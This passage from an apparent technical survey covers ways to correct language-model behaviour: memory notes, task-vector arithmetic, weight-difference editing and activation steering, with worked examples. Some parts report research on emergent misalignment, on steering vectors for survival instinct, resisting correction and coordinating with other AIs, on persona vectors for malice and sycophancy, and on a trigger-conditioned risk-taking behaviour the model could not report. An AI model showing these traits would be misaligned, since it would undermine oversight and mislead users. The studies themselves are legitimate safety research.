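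Zhou and colleagues also tested the whole system on new tasks after a learning period with simulated users. On the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated 39.2% of preferences with TellOnce, 81.5% with the best competing system and 100% without memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated 68.8% with TellOnce. Task scores stayed about the same.

Models also follow instructions less reliably as notes accumulate. In tests from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when this was the only instruction, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Newer models can follow more instructions at once, but when *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested 20 models with 10 to 500 rules, the strongest held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply.

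Notes can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Programmers often give coding agents a file of project instructions. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that agents followed these instructions well, but the files did not generally help them solve more tasks, and they raised costs by over 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) likewise found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs. The agents failed mostly because they wrote poor code, which knowing more about the project would not have fixed.

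Some stored notes influence answers they should not. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, even though the notes were true and came from ordinary use. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalise answers more often, although its prompt asked the model to use the notes where relevant, which may have added to the effect.

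### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin and colleagues have a short proof that a note in the context acts on a transformer block like a small change to its weights. In a simplified block, the attention output goes straight into the feed-forward network, whose first matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output without the note and $a+\delta$ the output with it. A weight change $M$ reproduces the note's effect if

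$$(W+M)\,a=W(a+\delta),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad Ma=W\delta.$$

The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$M=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

This matrix has rank one. ROME's formula gives the same matrix if $C$ is the identity matrix, $a$ is the key and $W(a+\delta)$ is the new value.

The derivation assumes that $a$ isn't zero and that the attention output reaches the rest of the block only through $W$. Real blocks also add the attention output back in later, so an exact match needs a second change that adds $\delta$ to a bias, much as a steering vector would. Each block in a stack needs its own pair of changes. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025)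 extends the analysis and again finds rank-one changes, but leaves models trained on language for later work.

The correction is still not permanent. The model never computes or stores $M$, and deleting the note makes $\delta$ zero. The matrix also depends on the current token. If $W$ is the identity, $a=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(0,1)$, then $M$ adds $(0,1)$ to that token's result. For another token with $a=(0,1)$, the same $M$ adds nothing, even if the note would have changed the result.

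Dherin and colleagues also write the changes caused by successive tokens as gradient steps, but acknowledge that any sequence of additions can take this form. A more informative result is that, in the special case of simplified attention and specially chosen weights, examples in the context have exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the total squared error over those examples.

For example, the one-weight email assistant starts at 50 words per question, and its context contains one example, a two-question email with a 60-word reply. At a learning rate of 0.1, it behaves as if its weight were 42, the same weight that one real gradient step would produce. If the example appears twice, the effective weight is 34, because both copies contribute the gradient calculated at 50. Two real steps would give 37.2, because the second step would recalculate the gradient at 42. When the example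 is removed from the context, the assistant returns to 50 words per question.

To get a lasting change, Dherin and colleagues looked for a single matrix that best approximates the right $M$ across many sample inputs. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the results with this matrix on new inputs approached those of the model with the full context as the number of samples grew. To deal with SERAC's growing store, Mitchell and colleagues had suggested periodically training a copy of the model to imitate the whole system, then emptying the store.

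## Adding and subtracting weight changes, from 2022

Fine-tuning a model on a set of corrections moves every weight by some amount. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed treating the list of these movements as a vector that designers can store and reuse. They called it a task vector. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\tau$ for the task vector, the edited model has the weights

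$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\tau.$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the fine-tuned model. A value of 0.5 applies half the change, and a negative value moves the weights in the opposite direction, which should weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught. Designers can also add the vectors from several fine-tuned copies, as long as they all have the same architecture.

The makers of the email assistant could keep one task vector for short replies and another for British spelling, and build a model with either, both or neither. Unlike a stored note, a task vector takes up no space in the context and needs no search to find it, but nobody can read it to check what it does. Producing each vector still takes gradient descent, so adding vectors only saves further training.

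### The first experiments

Ilharco and colleagues worked mainly with CLIP, a family of models that match images to written labels. They fine-tuned one copy on each of eight tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. Adding two task vectors produced a combined model with, on average, 98.9% of the separate copies' accuracy, and adding all eight produced one with 91.2%. Combining the vectors took no further training, though the researchers used held-out data to choose $\lambda$.

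They also tried to make CLIP forget each task by subtracting that task's vector. They used ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, to check for side effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest of the three CLIP models they tested.

| Change to the model | Task to forget, average | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 60.9 | 72.9 |
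| Gradient ascent on the task's loss | 3.9 | 16.3 |

Subtraction removed most of the skill. It also lowered the ImageNet score by 2.6 points, but the random vector did the same, so any weight change of that size may have this effect.

A test on toxic language is closer to correcting a chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. In samples of 1,000 texts per model, an automatic classifier rated 4.8% of the original model's texts as toxic, compared with 0.8% of the edited model's and 1.8% for a model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments. The edited model's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is small, at 8 toxic texts against 18. Both were a little worse than the original at predicting Wikipedia text, though the edited model was slightly better than the fine-tuned one.

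Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the toxic comments less likely, eliminated toxic output but destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. It starts out in the same direction as subtracting a task vector, but its steps can grow. Take a model with one weight $w$, which starts at 0, and the loss $2(w-1)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes smaller and smaller steps and settles at $w=1$. The task vector is therefore 1, and subtracting it puts $w$ at $-1$. With gradient ascent, the slope gets steeper as $w$ moves away from 1. Each step multiplies that distance by 1.4, and after ten steps $w$ is at about $-28$. In this case, subtracting a fixed vector is safer than repeatedly recomputing the gradient.

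### Sums of task vectors and joint training

Suppose one office has corrected the assistant's reply length and another its tone. The designer could train one model on both sets of corrections, or fine-tune two copies separately and add their task vectors. The theorem in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, by Zhou and colleagues, states how much the two results differ.

Let $L_t$ be the loss for task $t$. Each copy takes $k$ steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of $\eta$, and the designer multiplies the sum of the task vectors by $\alpha$. The comparison is with $k$ steps of joint training on the summed losses at a rate of $\alpha\eta$. After one step, the results are identical, because every gradient comes from the same starting point. From the second step on, each copy measures its gradient at a different point from the jointly trained model, because the other task's corrections have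 not moved it. For two tasks, two steps and $\alpha=1$, the gap is

$$\theta_{\text{sum}}-\theta_{\text{joint}}=-\eta^2\big(H_1\nabla L_2+H_2\nabla L_1\big)+O(\eta^3).$$

Here $H_t$ is the curvature of task $t$'s loss, and everything is measured at the starting point. The last term stands for smaller corrections of order $\eta^3$ and above. (The paper's main statement has a plus sign in front of the $\eta^2$ term, but its proof gives a minus sign.)

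For example, the losses $L_1=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $L_2=2(w-1)^2$ are both lowest at $w=1$. The table shows the value of $w$, starting from $w=0$ with $\eta=0.1$.

| | Trained on $L_1$ | Trained on $L_2$ | Task vectors added | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After 2 steps | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| After 5 steps | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 0.97 |
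| At convergence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The curvatures are 1 and 4 and the starting slopes are $-1$ and $-4$, so the formula gives a gap of $0.01\times(4+4)=0.08$ after two steps, as in the table. At convergence, the added vectors overshoot so far that the joint loss is 2.5, the same as before training. Multiplying the sum by one half puts $w$ at 1 and removes the overshoot.

Scaling works here because both tasks need the same change to the same weight. Suppose a second weight, used only by the first task, should also go from 0 to 1. The sum puts this weight at 1 and halving the sum leaves it at 0.5, so no single value of $\alpha$ is right for both weights.

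Zhou and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the $\eta^2$ term for simple feed-forward networks. One factor in it is $k(k-1)/2$, which is 1 for two steps, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. The true gap may be much smaller than this limit, but the proof doesn't rule out a large one after long training.

The theorem sounds more general than it is because the paper counts training in epochs, or passes through all the training data. In the proof, each step uses all the data at once, so an epoch is a single step. A model that trains on 10,000 examples in batches of 100 takes 100 steps per epoch, so the exact result no longer applies after one epoch. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Donato Crisostomi, who co-wrote the paper, lists both Adam and mini-batch training with momentum as open problems.

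The experiments used seven image-classification benchmarks. Combining copies after one epoch of fine-tuning worked about as well as combining fully trained ones. In the first five epochs, gradients had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of the first epoch (1 would mean the same direction). In Crisostomi's thesis, the total movement had a similarity above 0.6 with that of the first epoch through ten epochs. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of 53 degrees, so the early gradient is a rough guide to where training ends up, at least for image classifiers.

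The gap shrinks if the designer adds the vectors more often. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers alternated short rounds of fine-tuning with merging, starting each round from the merged model. For the same total training, more frequent merging gave better results. In the example, merging after every step gives 0.75 after two steps, the same as joint training. But merging after every step is joint gradient descent, so the designer needs all the tasks' data throughout.

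### Interference between vectors

A task vector for short replies to meeting requests should not change replies about contracts. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard call this property weight disentanglement in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). It holds if, after several vectors are added to a model, each vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task, so that output on inputs from none of the tasks stays the same as the original model's. Interference occurs when a vector changes the output on any other input.

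Interference is easiest to calculate in a linearised model, which replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its original weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+J(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The matrix $J(x)$ contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. Adding a task vector $\tau$ changes the output for $x$ by $J(x)\tau$, whatever other vectors the designer has added. The vector therefore does not interfere with other tasks if $J(x)\tau=0$ for every input outside its own task.

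Suppose the email assistant sets the length of a reply at $a$ words per question plus $b$ words per contract clause. A typical meeting email has two questions and no clauses, and a typical contract email has one question and three clauses. One group of users wants meeting replies to be 40 words shorter, and another wants contract replies to be 50 words longer. Gradient descent on each group's corrections gives the first two task vectors in the table.

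| Change to $(a,b)$ | Meeting reply | Contract reply |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting vector, $(-20,\,0)$ | −40 words | −20 words |
| Contract vector, $(5,\,15)$ | +10 words | +50 words |
| Sum, $(-15,\,15)$ | −30 words | +30 words |
| Joint training, $(-20,\,23.3)$ | −40 words | +50 words |

Each vector spoils part of the other's correction because both kinds of email contain questions. Joint training satisfies both groups. This model is already linear in its weights, so linearity alone doesn't prevent interference.

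It does make interference easy to penalise during fine-tuning. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty proportional to $\tau^{\top}G\tau$, where $G$ is the average of $J(x)^{\top}J(x)$ over the other task's inputs. $\tau^{\top}G\tau$ equals the average squared change that the vector causes in the other task's outputs. In the example, the penalty changes the meeting vector to $(-20,\,6.7)$, which has no effect on contract replies, and the contract vector to $(0,\,16.7)$, which has no effect on meeting replies. Their sum is $(-20,\,23.3)$, the same change that joint training produces.

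The two groups would need to exchange only the matrices $G$, so they could keep their emails private. But $G$ has an entry for every pair of weights, or $10^{16}$ entries for a model with 100 million weights. Porrello and colleagues therefore approximate each layer's part of $G$ by combining two small matrices. One is the average of $aa^{\top}$ over the layer's inputs $a$, the same kind of matrix that ROME uses to protect existing facts.

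Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to right angles to each other, except when the tasks are similar, such as two kinds of digit reading. This may help explain why the vectors interfere so little in the first experiments. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, suggest that a well-trained model uses different internal features for different tasks. They prove that a linearised model is disentangled if the tasks share no features, but concede that tasks rarely meet this condition in practice.

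Interference gets worse as the number of tasks grows. In Crisostomi's thesis, simply adding the task vectors raised a small CLIP model's score from 48.3% to 70.8% on eight tasks, but only from 56.1% to 60.5% on 20 tasks.

Several methods try to repair the vectors after training. TIES deletes the smallest changes from each vector, adds up the remaining changes to decide whether each weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three vectors would change a weight by 3, −1 and 0.1, it typically uses 3. DARE deletes 90 to 99% of the changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, but fails when fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot. The thesis's method, TSV-Merge, keeps only the strongest directions in each layer's change and adjusts them so that different tasks' directions are at right angles. It scored 85.9% on the eight tasks, so much of the loss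 under plain addition was avoidable.

### Whether the network has to be linear

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the linearised model from the start. According to Crisostomi's thesis, this improved accuracy by up to 5 points when adding task vectors and by up to 13 points when subtracting them.

In the original experiments, when the researchers applied task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to a linearised model, accuracy after addition fell significantly. Ordinary task vectors therefore work partly through nonlinear effects. For subtraction, however, the linearised model did better even with these vectors.

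Liu and colleagues' 2026 results show a similar split. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the columns of each layer's weight change at right angles to one another and limits their length. They argue that this also pushes the vectors for different tasks towards right angles. The table gives results in per cent for the same eight tasks and the largest CLIP model. For addition, higher is better. For subtraction, the table shows the remaining accuracy on the task to be forgotten, so lower is better. Subtraction also had to keep ImageNet accuracy above 95% of its original value.

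| Type of fine-tuning | Addition | Addition with OrthoReg | Subtraction | Subtraction with OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1 | 88.2 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| Linearised | 86.2 | 87.5 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Attention layers only | 87.8 | 90.4 | 24.9 | 14.7 |
| Low-rank adapters on attention layers | 87.0 | 89.2 | 22.2 | 13.9 |

Linearised fine-tuning was clearly best for subtraction but not for addition, where training only the attention layers did better without any linearisation.

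Liu and colleagues also report that with OrthoReg, the combined model reached 100% of the separate copies' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, which they take as a sign that interference has almost disappeared. But OrthoReg seems to make the separate copies less accurate. Dividing the combined accuracy by the reported percentage suggests that the copies averaged about 88%, compared with about 94% without OrthoReg. A designer who cares about only one correction might prefer a copy trained without it.

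Linearised models are also slow. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, report that linearisation doubles the computation in both training and use, and can lower accuracy on individual tasks. They train an ordinary network to produce activations like those of a linearised one that trains alongside it. The ordinary network outperforms the linearised one and needs no extra computation to run, although training still takes more. They conclude that adding task vectors doesn't require strict linearity, only changes that are roughly linear and mostly affect their own task.

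### Subtracting one fine-tuned copy from another

The simplest way to correct a behaviour with task vectors is to fine-tune a copy of the model on bad examples and subtract the resulting weight change. This looked promising in the GPT-2 experiment, but the only check for side effects was how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that, for Llama 2 7B, plain subtraction of a toxicity vector could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

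The researchers attribute this to components that the toxicity vector shares with the vectors for other tasks. They compared the toxicity vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, whose training data included physics books and Roman novels, and removed the shared components. Subtracting the remainder did reduce toxicity while preserving accuracy on the other tests.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a more direct way to remove the common part. The designer fine-tunes one copy on examples of the wanted behaviour and another on examples of the unwanted behaviour, giving weights $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$. The corrected model is

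$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,(\theta_+-\theta_-).$$

Suppose the email assistant has one weight for length and one for formality, and all the training emails come from a formal office. Fine-tuning on short replies changes the two weights by $(-20,\,6)$, and fine-tuning on long replies changes them by $(15,\,6)$. Adding only the short-reply vector would make the assistant briefer but more formal, while subtracting only the long-reply vector would make it briefer but less formal. Subtracting the long-reply vector from the short-reply vector gives $(-35,\,0)$, which affects only length. Scaling this by $\lambda=0.57$ reduces the length weight by about 20.

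The cancellation depends on the two sets of examples being alike in every other way. If people wrote most of the short replies on their phones, the difference will also reflect typing errors and missing greetings. A user's edits are a good source of matched examples because each edited draft answers the same email as the original.

This method is closely related to direct preference optimisation. Let $y_w$ be the wanted reply to email $x$ and $y_l$ the unwanted one. If each copy takes a single gradient step on all its examples, then

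$$\theta_+-\theta_-=\eta\;\text{average of}\;\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

DPO's update contains the same bracketed term, multiplied by a factor that starts out equal for every pair. The first step of both methods therefore moves the weights in exactly the same direction.

The two methods diverge on the second step, when DPO's factor begins to differ between pairs. Each copy keeps training on its own examples without comparing them with the other's, so the designer has to compensate by choosing $\lambda$. Using the difference between the two copies is still less likely to ruin the model than DPO without its factor, which keeps pushing down the rejected answers, much like gradient ascent. The copy trained on unwanted replies uses gradient descent, which slows down as its loss falls, so its task vector stays limited in size.

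Ilharco and colleagues' experiments with analogies give some evidence that such differences can isolate one change. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews, they took the task vector of a model trained on labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference in weights between a model trained on unlabelled Yelp text and one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. With a medium-sized T5 model, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. The difference therefore supplied most of the improvement that the labels would have given, but that improvement was only 1.1 percentage points.

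Subtracting one copy from another takes two training runs instead of the one needed for ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. But the designer can later adjust the strength of the correction, or undo it exactly, without training again. Increasing $\lambda$ strengthens every effect in the vector, including unwanted ones, so the designer has to trade the correction against its side effects.

Fine-tuning a copy of a model on bad behaviour can also cause emergent misalignment, where the copy behaves badly on unrelated tasks, as in Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code. Subtracting the copy's weight change would then push behaviour on those tasks in the opposite direction too, and a test that covered only programming would not detect the change.

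## Adding vectors to a model's activations, from 2022

A designer can compute a steering vector without any fine-tuning, using the activations that the model produces on a set of examples. A task vector requires at least one fine-tuning run.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters introduced steering vectors for language models in 2022. They still used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model write a chosen sentence. In 2023, Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. This needs no training, but accidental differences between the two prompts also end up in the vector. Rimsky and colleagues then developed contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations over many pairs of prompts.

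### From examples to a vector

To make the email assistant's replies shorter with CAA, a designer would go through five steps.

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same email, one short and one long.
2. Run the model on each email with each reply attached, and record the activations of one layer at the last token.
3. Average the activations for the short replies and subtract the average for the long ones.
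4. Multiply the result by a strength $\alpha$.
5. Add it to the same layer's activations at every token the model writes.

If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the wanted and unwanted reply in pair $i$, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are their centroids, then

$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^+-h_i^-\big)=c_+-c_-,\qquad h_t\leftarrow h_t+\alpha v.$$

Rocchio's optimal query also points along the difference between two centroids. His working formula adds this difference to the query, just as step 5 adds it to $h_t$. The negative centroid can have full weight here because each unwanted reply is paired with a wanted reply to the same email, as rejected answers are paired with preferred ones in preference training.

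Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is higher when a reply is short, and the second is higher when it is formal.

| | Short reply | Long reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Email 2 | (3, 3) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Email 3 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, −1) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is $(2,0)$. If the activations for a new email are $(1,3)$, steering with $\alpha=1$ changes them to $(3,3)$, which should make the reply shorter without changing how formal it is.

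### Matching the examples

The method only works if the behaviour lies along roughly the same direction for different inputs. If short replies to questions differed from long ones by $(0,3)$, and short replies to complaints differed by $(0,-3)$, the average would be zero, and adding it would do nothing even though each group would have a usable vector. A single centroid caused a similar problem for the trademark lawyer who wanted pages about both the animal and the car maker.

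The wanted and unwanted examples should differ only in the behaviour being corrected, as with the difference between two fine-tuned copies. Suppose the short replies all went to colleagues and the long ones to clients, with averages of $(4,1)$ and $(2,4)$. The vector is then $(2,-3)$, and adding it to $(1,3)$ gives $(3,0)$. The assistant writes briefly to a client, but in the tone it would use with a friend. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, sentence structure, shared words, answer format and task framing as differences that can get into a vector this way.

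The system builds vectors that make a model use one word instead of another, and it matches the prompts automatically. Each prompt is a list of clues, as in a guessing game. To replace "treasury" with "bank", one list might contain "money, finance, teller, account" and the other "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The shared clues keep the subject the same. The system discards pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, and another language model rejects pairs that are unbalanced or give the answer away. The system also checks that a simple classifier can use the model's activations to tell the two kinds of list apart. About 130 of every 500 pairs pass.

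In tests with 15 target words on Llama 3.1 8B, sentences that called for the original word scored an average of 0.66 out of 2 for switching to the new one, so the change was often partial or absent. Side effects were small, as sentences on unrelated subjects scored only 0.18 and their perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is) rose by 0.08. A cruder vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings, raised perplexity by 1.42.

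### Inputs on which steering backfires

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) tested CAA on a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers, one showing a certain behaviour and the other its opposite. They added the vector at layer 13 and chose its strength using separate questions.

The table's first two columns of figures give the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The last two give the change in this probability, in percentage points, on questions where the unsteered model already favoured that answer. The classifier vector comes from inference-time intervention, which trains a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of activations and uses the classifier's weights as the steering vector. One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle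 in decision theory.

| Behaviour | CAA vector added | CAA vector subtracted | Already favoured, CAA | Already favoured, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69 | 14 | −9 | +9 |
| Accepting correction | 86 | 24 | −44 | +11 |
| One-boxing | 65 | 32 | −7 | +12 |
| Refusing requests | 88 | 23 | −34 | +3 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 65 | 14 | −21 | +1 |
| Survival instinct | 62 | 22 | −53 | +7 |
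| Wealth seeking | 64 | 28 | −24 | +10 |

Adding the vector and subtracting it gave results at least 33 points apart for every behaviour, so the vector does control the answers. But it made answers worse on questions where the model needed no correction. This does not show in the averages because the gains on other questions were large.

A possible reason is that the vector, which moves the average unwanted activation to the average wanted one, moves every input equally far, whether or not the input needs moving. Rocchio's formula has the same fault. In the email example, steering changes the average short reply from $(4,2)$ to $(6,2)$, which is beyond all the examples, and the later layers may not handle such values well. In the case Im and Li plotted, the classifier vector pointed in a similar direction to the CAA vector but was much shorter, so length probably explains part of the difference.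 A designer could also add the vector only when the activations show that the input needs it, but this requires a second component that can make mistakes.

Steering had less effect when the model wrote its own answers than when it answered multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 rated how strongly each written answer showed the behaviour, on a ten-point scale. Adding the CAA vector instead of subtracting it changed the rating by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. The classifier vector had more effect on three of the seven behaviours, including accepting correction, where it changed the rating by 7.6 points and CAA by 2.3. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate the effect a user would notice and may make the less effective method look better.

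### Asking instead of steering

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compared ways of making a language model write about a given concept. Prompting worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Vectors computed from differences between average activations were good at detecting a concept in a text but much worse at making the model write about it. A user who wants short replies should probably start by asking for them. Steering is more attractive when the model doesn't follow the instruction, or when the designer wants to adjust the strength of the effect continuously.

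Stronger steering can make a model's output worse. *Why Steering Works* gave models pairs of matching answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and varied the steering strength $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increased, the log-odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one at first rose linearly and then levelled off. The combined probability of the two answers fell as steering got stronger, because the model put more probability on incoherent or irrelevant text. Scaling a low-rank adapter or a direct weight change produced similar curves, so this trade-off is not specific to steering.

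The paper attributes the decline to activations leaving the region the model normally uses. A formula based on this idea fits the curves closely, but it has up to nine adjustable parameters, so the fit is only weak evidence for the explanation.

### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, applied the same subtraction to traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model turns a short description of the trait into contrasting instructions and test questions. The program then subtracts the average activations for answers without the trait from the average for answers that show it.

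The vector can help detect side effects of training. When fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the model tended to show more of that trait. This held for fine-tuning on some of the flawed data that causes emergent misalignment.

Subtracting the vector after such fine-tuning weakened the trait but could also reduce general ability. Chen, Arditi and colleagues therefore tried adding the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the examples.

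Suppose the training examples teach a useful skill, which requires a shift of $(0,1)$ at some layer, but also shift the activations by $(2,0)$ towards flattery. Ordinary fine-tuning learns the full shift, $(2,1)$. If the designer adds $(2,0)$ throughout training, the loss gradient in that direction is zero, and the weights learn only $(0,1)$. Removing the vector after training leaves the skill without the flattery. If the vector were inaccurate, say $(2,0.5)$, the weights would learn $(0,0.5)$, only half the skill.

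Subtracting $(2,0)$ after training would work just as well in this linear example, but in the study's language models, steering during training preserved general ability better than steering afterward.

### What the average optimises

Im and Li prove that the average difference is the best steering vector in one particular sense. It minimises the squared distance between each steered unwanted activation and the wanted activation from the same pair:

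$$L(v)=\mathbb E\,\lVert h^+-h^--v\rVert^2,\qquad \nabla L(v)=2\,(v-\bar d),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of $h^+-h^-$. The gradient is zero only at $v=\bar d$. Gradient descent that starts from zero moves straight towards this point. In the email example, with a learning rate of 0.25, the first entry of $v$ goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2, while the second stays at 0. For this loss, computing one average therefore gives exactly the vector that many gradient steps would reach.

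The classifier's first gradient step from zero points in the same direction, giving the weight vector $w=\tfrac{\eta}{4}\bar d$. From the second step on, activations that the classifier already separates well contribute less to the gradient, so the direction of $w$ can drift away from that of $\bar d$.

Representation engineering, another common method, uses the direction along which the differences vary most, called their first principal component. In the email example, this direction is $(0.71,-0.71)$, which changes formality as much as length. The method did worse than CAA on all seven behaviours in Im and Li's multiple-choice tests.

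The loss in the proof compares activations with one another and does not depend on what the model then writes. This limitation matters more than the choice between these methods. Suppose the first activation only registers that a reply is short, and the later layers set the length of the next reply from the second activation alone. The vector $(2,0)$ separates short replies from long ones perfectly, but adding it doesn't make replies shorter. A gradient computed from the model's output would point along the second activation instead.

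Adding a steering vector amounts to changing a bias, so a designer can train the vector on the model's output like any other parameter. *Why Steering Works* compared averaged and trained vectors with two kinds of weight change. The table gives percentage accuracy on a test of the personality trait psychopathy, and scores from 0 to 2 on ten AxBench concepts. The AxBench score combines use of the concept, instruction following and fluency. All three trained methods in the table used the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

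| Method | Trait, Gemma 2 9B | AxBench, Gemma 2 9B | Trait, Qwen 2.5 7B | AxBench, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.47 |
| Averaged vector | 53 | 1.06 | 55 | 1.00 |
| Trained vector | 97 | 1.45 | 97 | 1.58 |
| Low-rank adapter | 100 | 1.52 | 99 | 1.32 |
| Direct weight change | 100 | 1.45 | 97 | 1.13 |

The trained vector did about as well as the weight changes, and better on Qwen's AxBench concepts. The averaged vector has the same form and size but did much worse, and it barely worked on the trait test. Its weakness here therefore came mostly from how the researchers found it, not from the limits of adding a vector. The comparison did not include prompting, which had done best in the original AxBench tests.

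The paper's own training objective, SPLIT, raised the vector's AxBench score to 1.65 on both models. SPLIT trains on both the wanted and unwanted answers to keep the text fluent. It also adds a penalty that applies until the wanted answer is more likely than the unwanted one by a set margin. While it applies, the penalty's gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, as in direct preference optimisation.

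### Adapters that learn one direction

If a trained vector can do as well as a low-rank adapter, some adapters may do little more than add a vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found several such adapters in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied cases where a model draws a conclusion that its training examples never state. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many made-up situations can later report that it is risk-seeking. In another task, the model learns the distances from "City 12345" to other cities and works out that City 12345 is Tokyo.

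The researchers trained adapters on the feed-forward part of a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. They then recorded what each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line, but they may have differed in size and sign, which the similarity measure ignored.

The researchers also tested the average direction as a fixed steering vector, with no adapter. On a task where the model had to work out a hidden function, this matched the adapter in early layers, but the results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained directly by gradient descent did as well as the adapters or better on the risk, function and city tasks. For cities and functions, the researchers added the vector only at the code name, so its effect depended on the code name appearing, although the vector itself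 contained no such condition.

An obvious way to get a vector for City 12345 is to subtract the activations for the code name from those for "Tokyo". Vectors made this way also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from them. The trained vectors also differed from one another when training started from different random numbers. Many vectors can therefore produce the same behaviour, so finding one doesn't show that the model itself represents the concept along that direction.

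Adding a fixed vector at the last token trained the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, although this task seemed to require more than a constant. The vector worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, probably because it changed how that token attended to the trigger. But neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, so we can't tell from this task whether an adapter would generalise better.

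Other adapters vary the strength of their vectors with the input. An adapter of rank $r$ changes a layer's output to

$$Wh+\sum_{i=1}^{r}(c_i\cdot h)\,v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ acts as a steering vector and $c_i\cdot h$ sets its strength. For an email assistant, $c_i\cdot h$ might be large for meeting requests and zero for contracts.

Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, trained such adapters on summaries in which every token was labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the source document. The adapters were trained only to predict these labels, not to write summaries. The researchers then removed the prediction component, kept the adapters and used the model to generate text. On 11 datasets not used in training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.871 for factual consistency with this method, compared with 0.853 after ordinary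 fine-tuning and 0.847 after direct preference optimisation.

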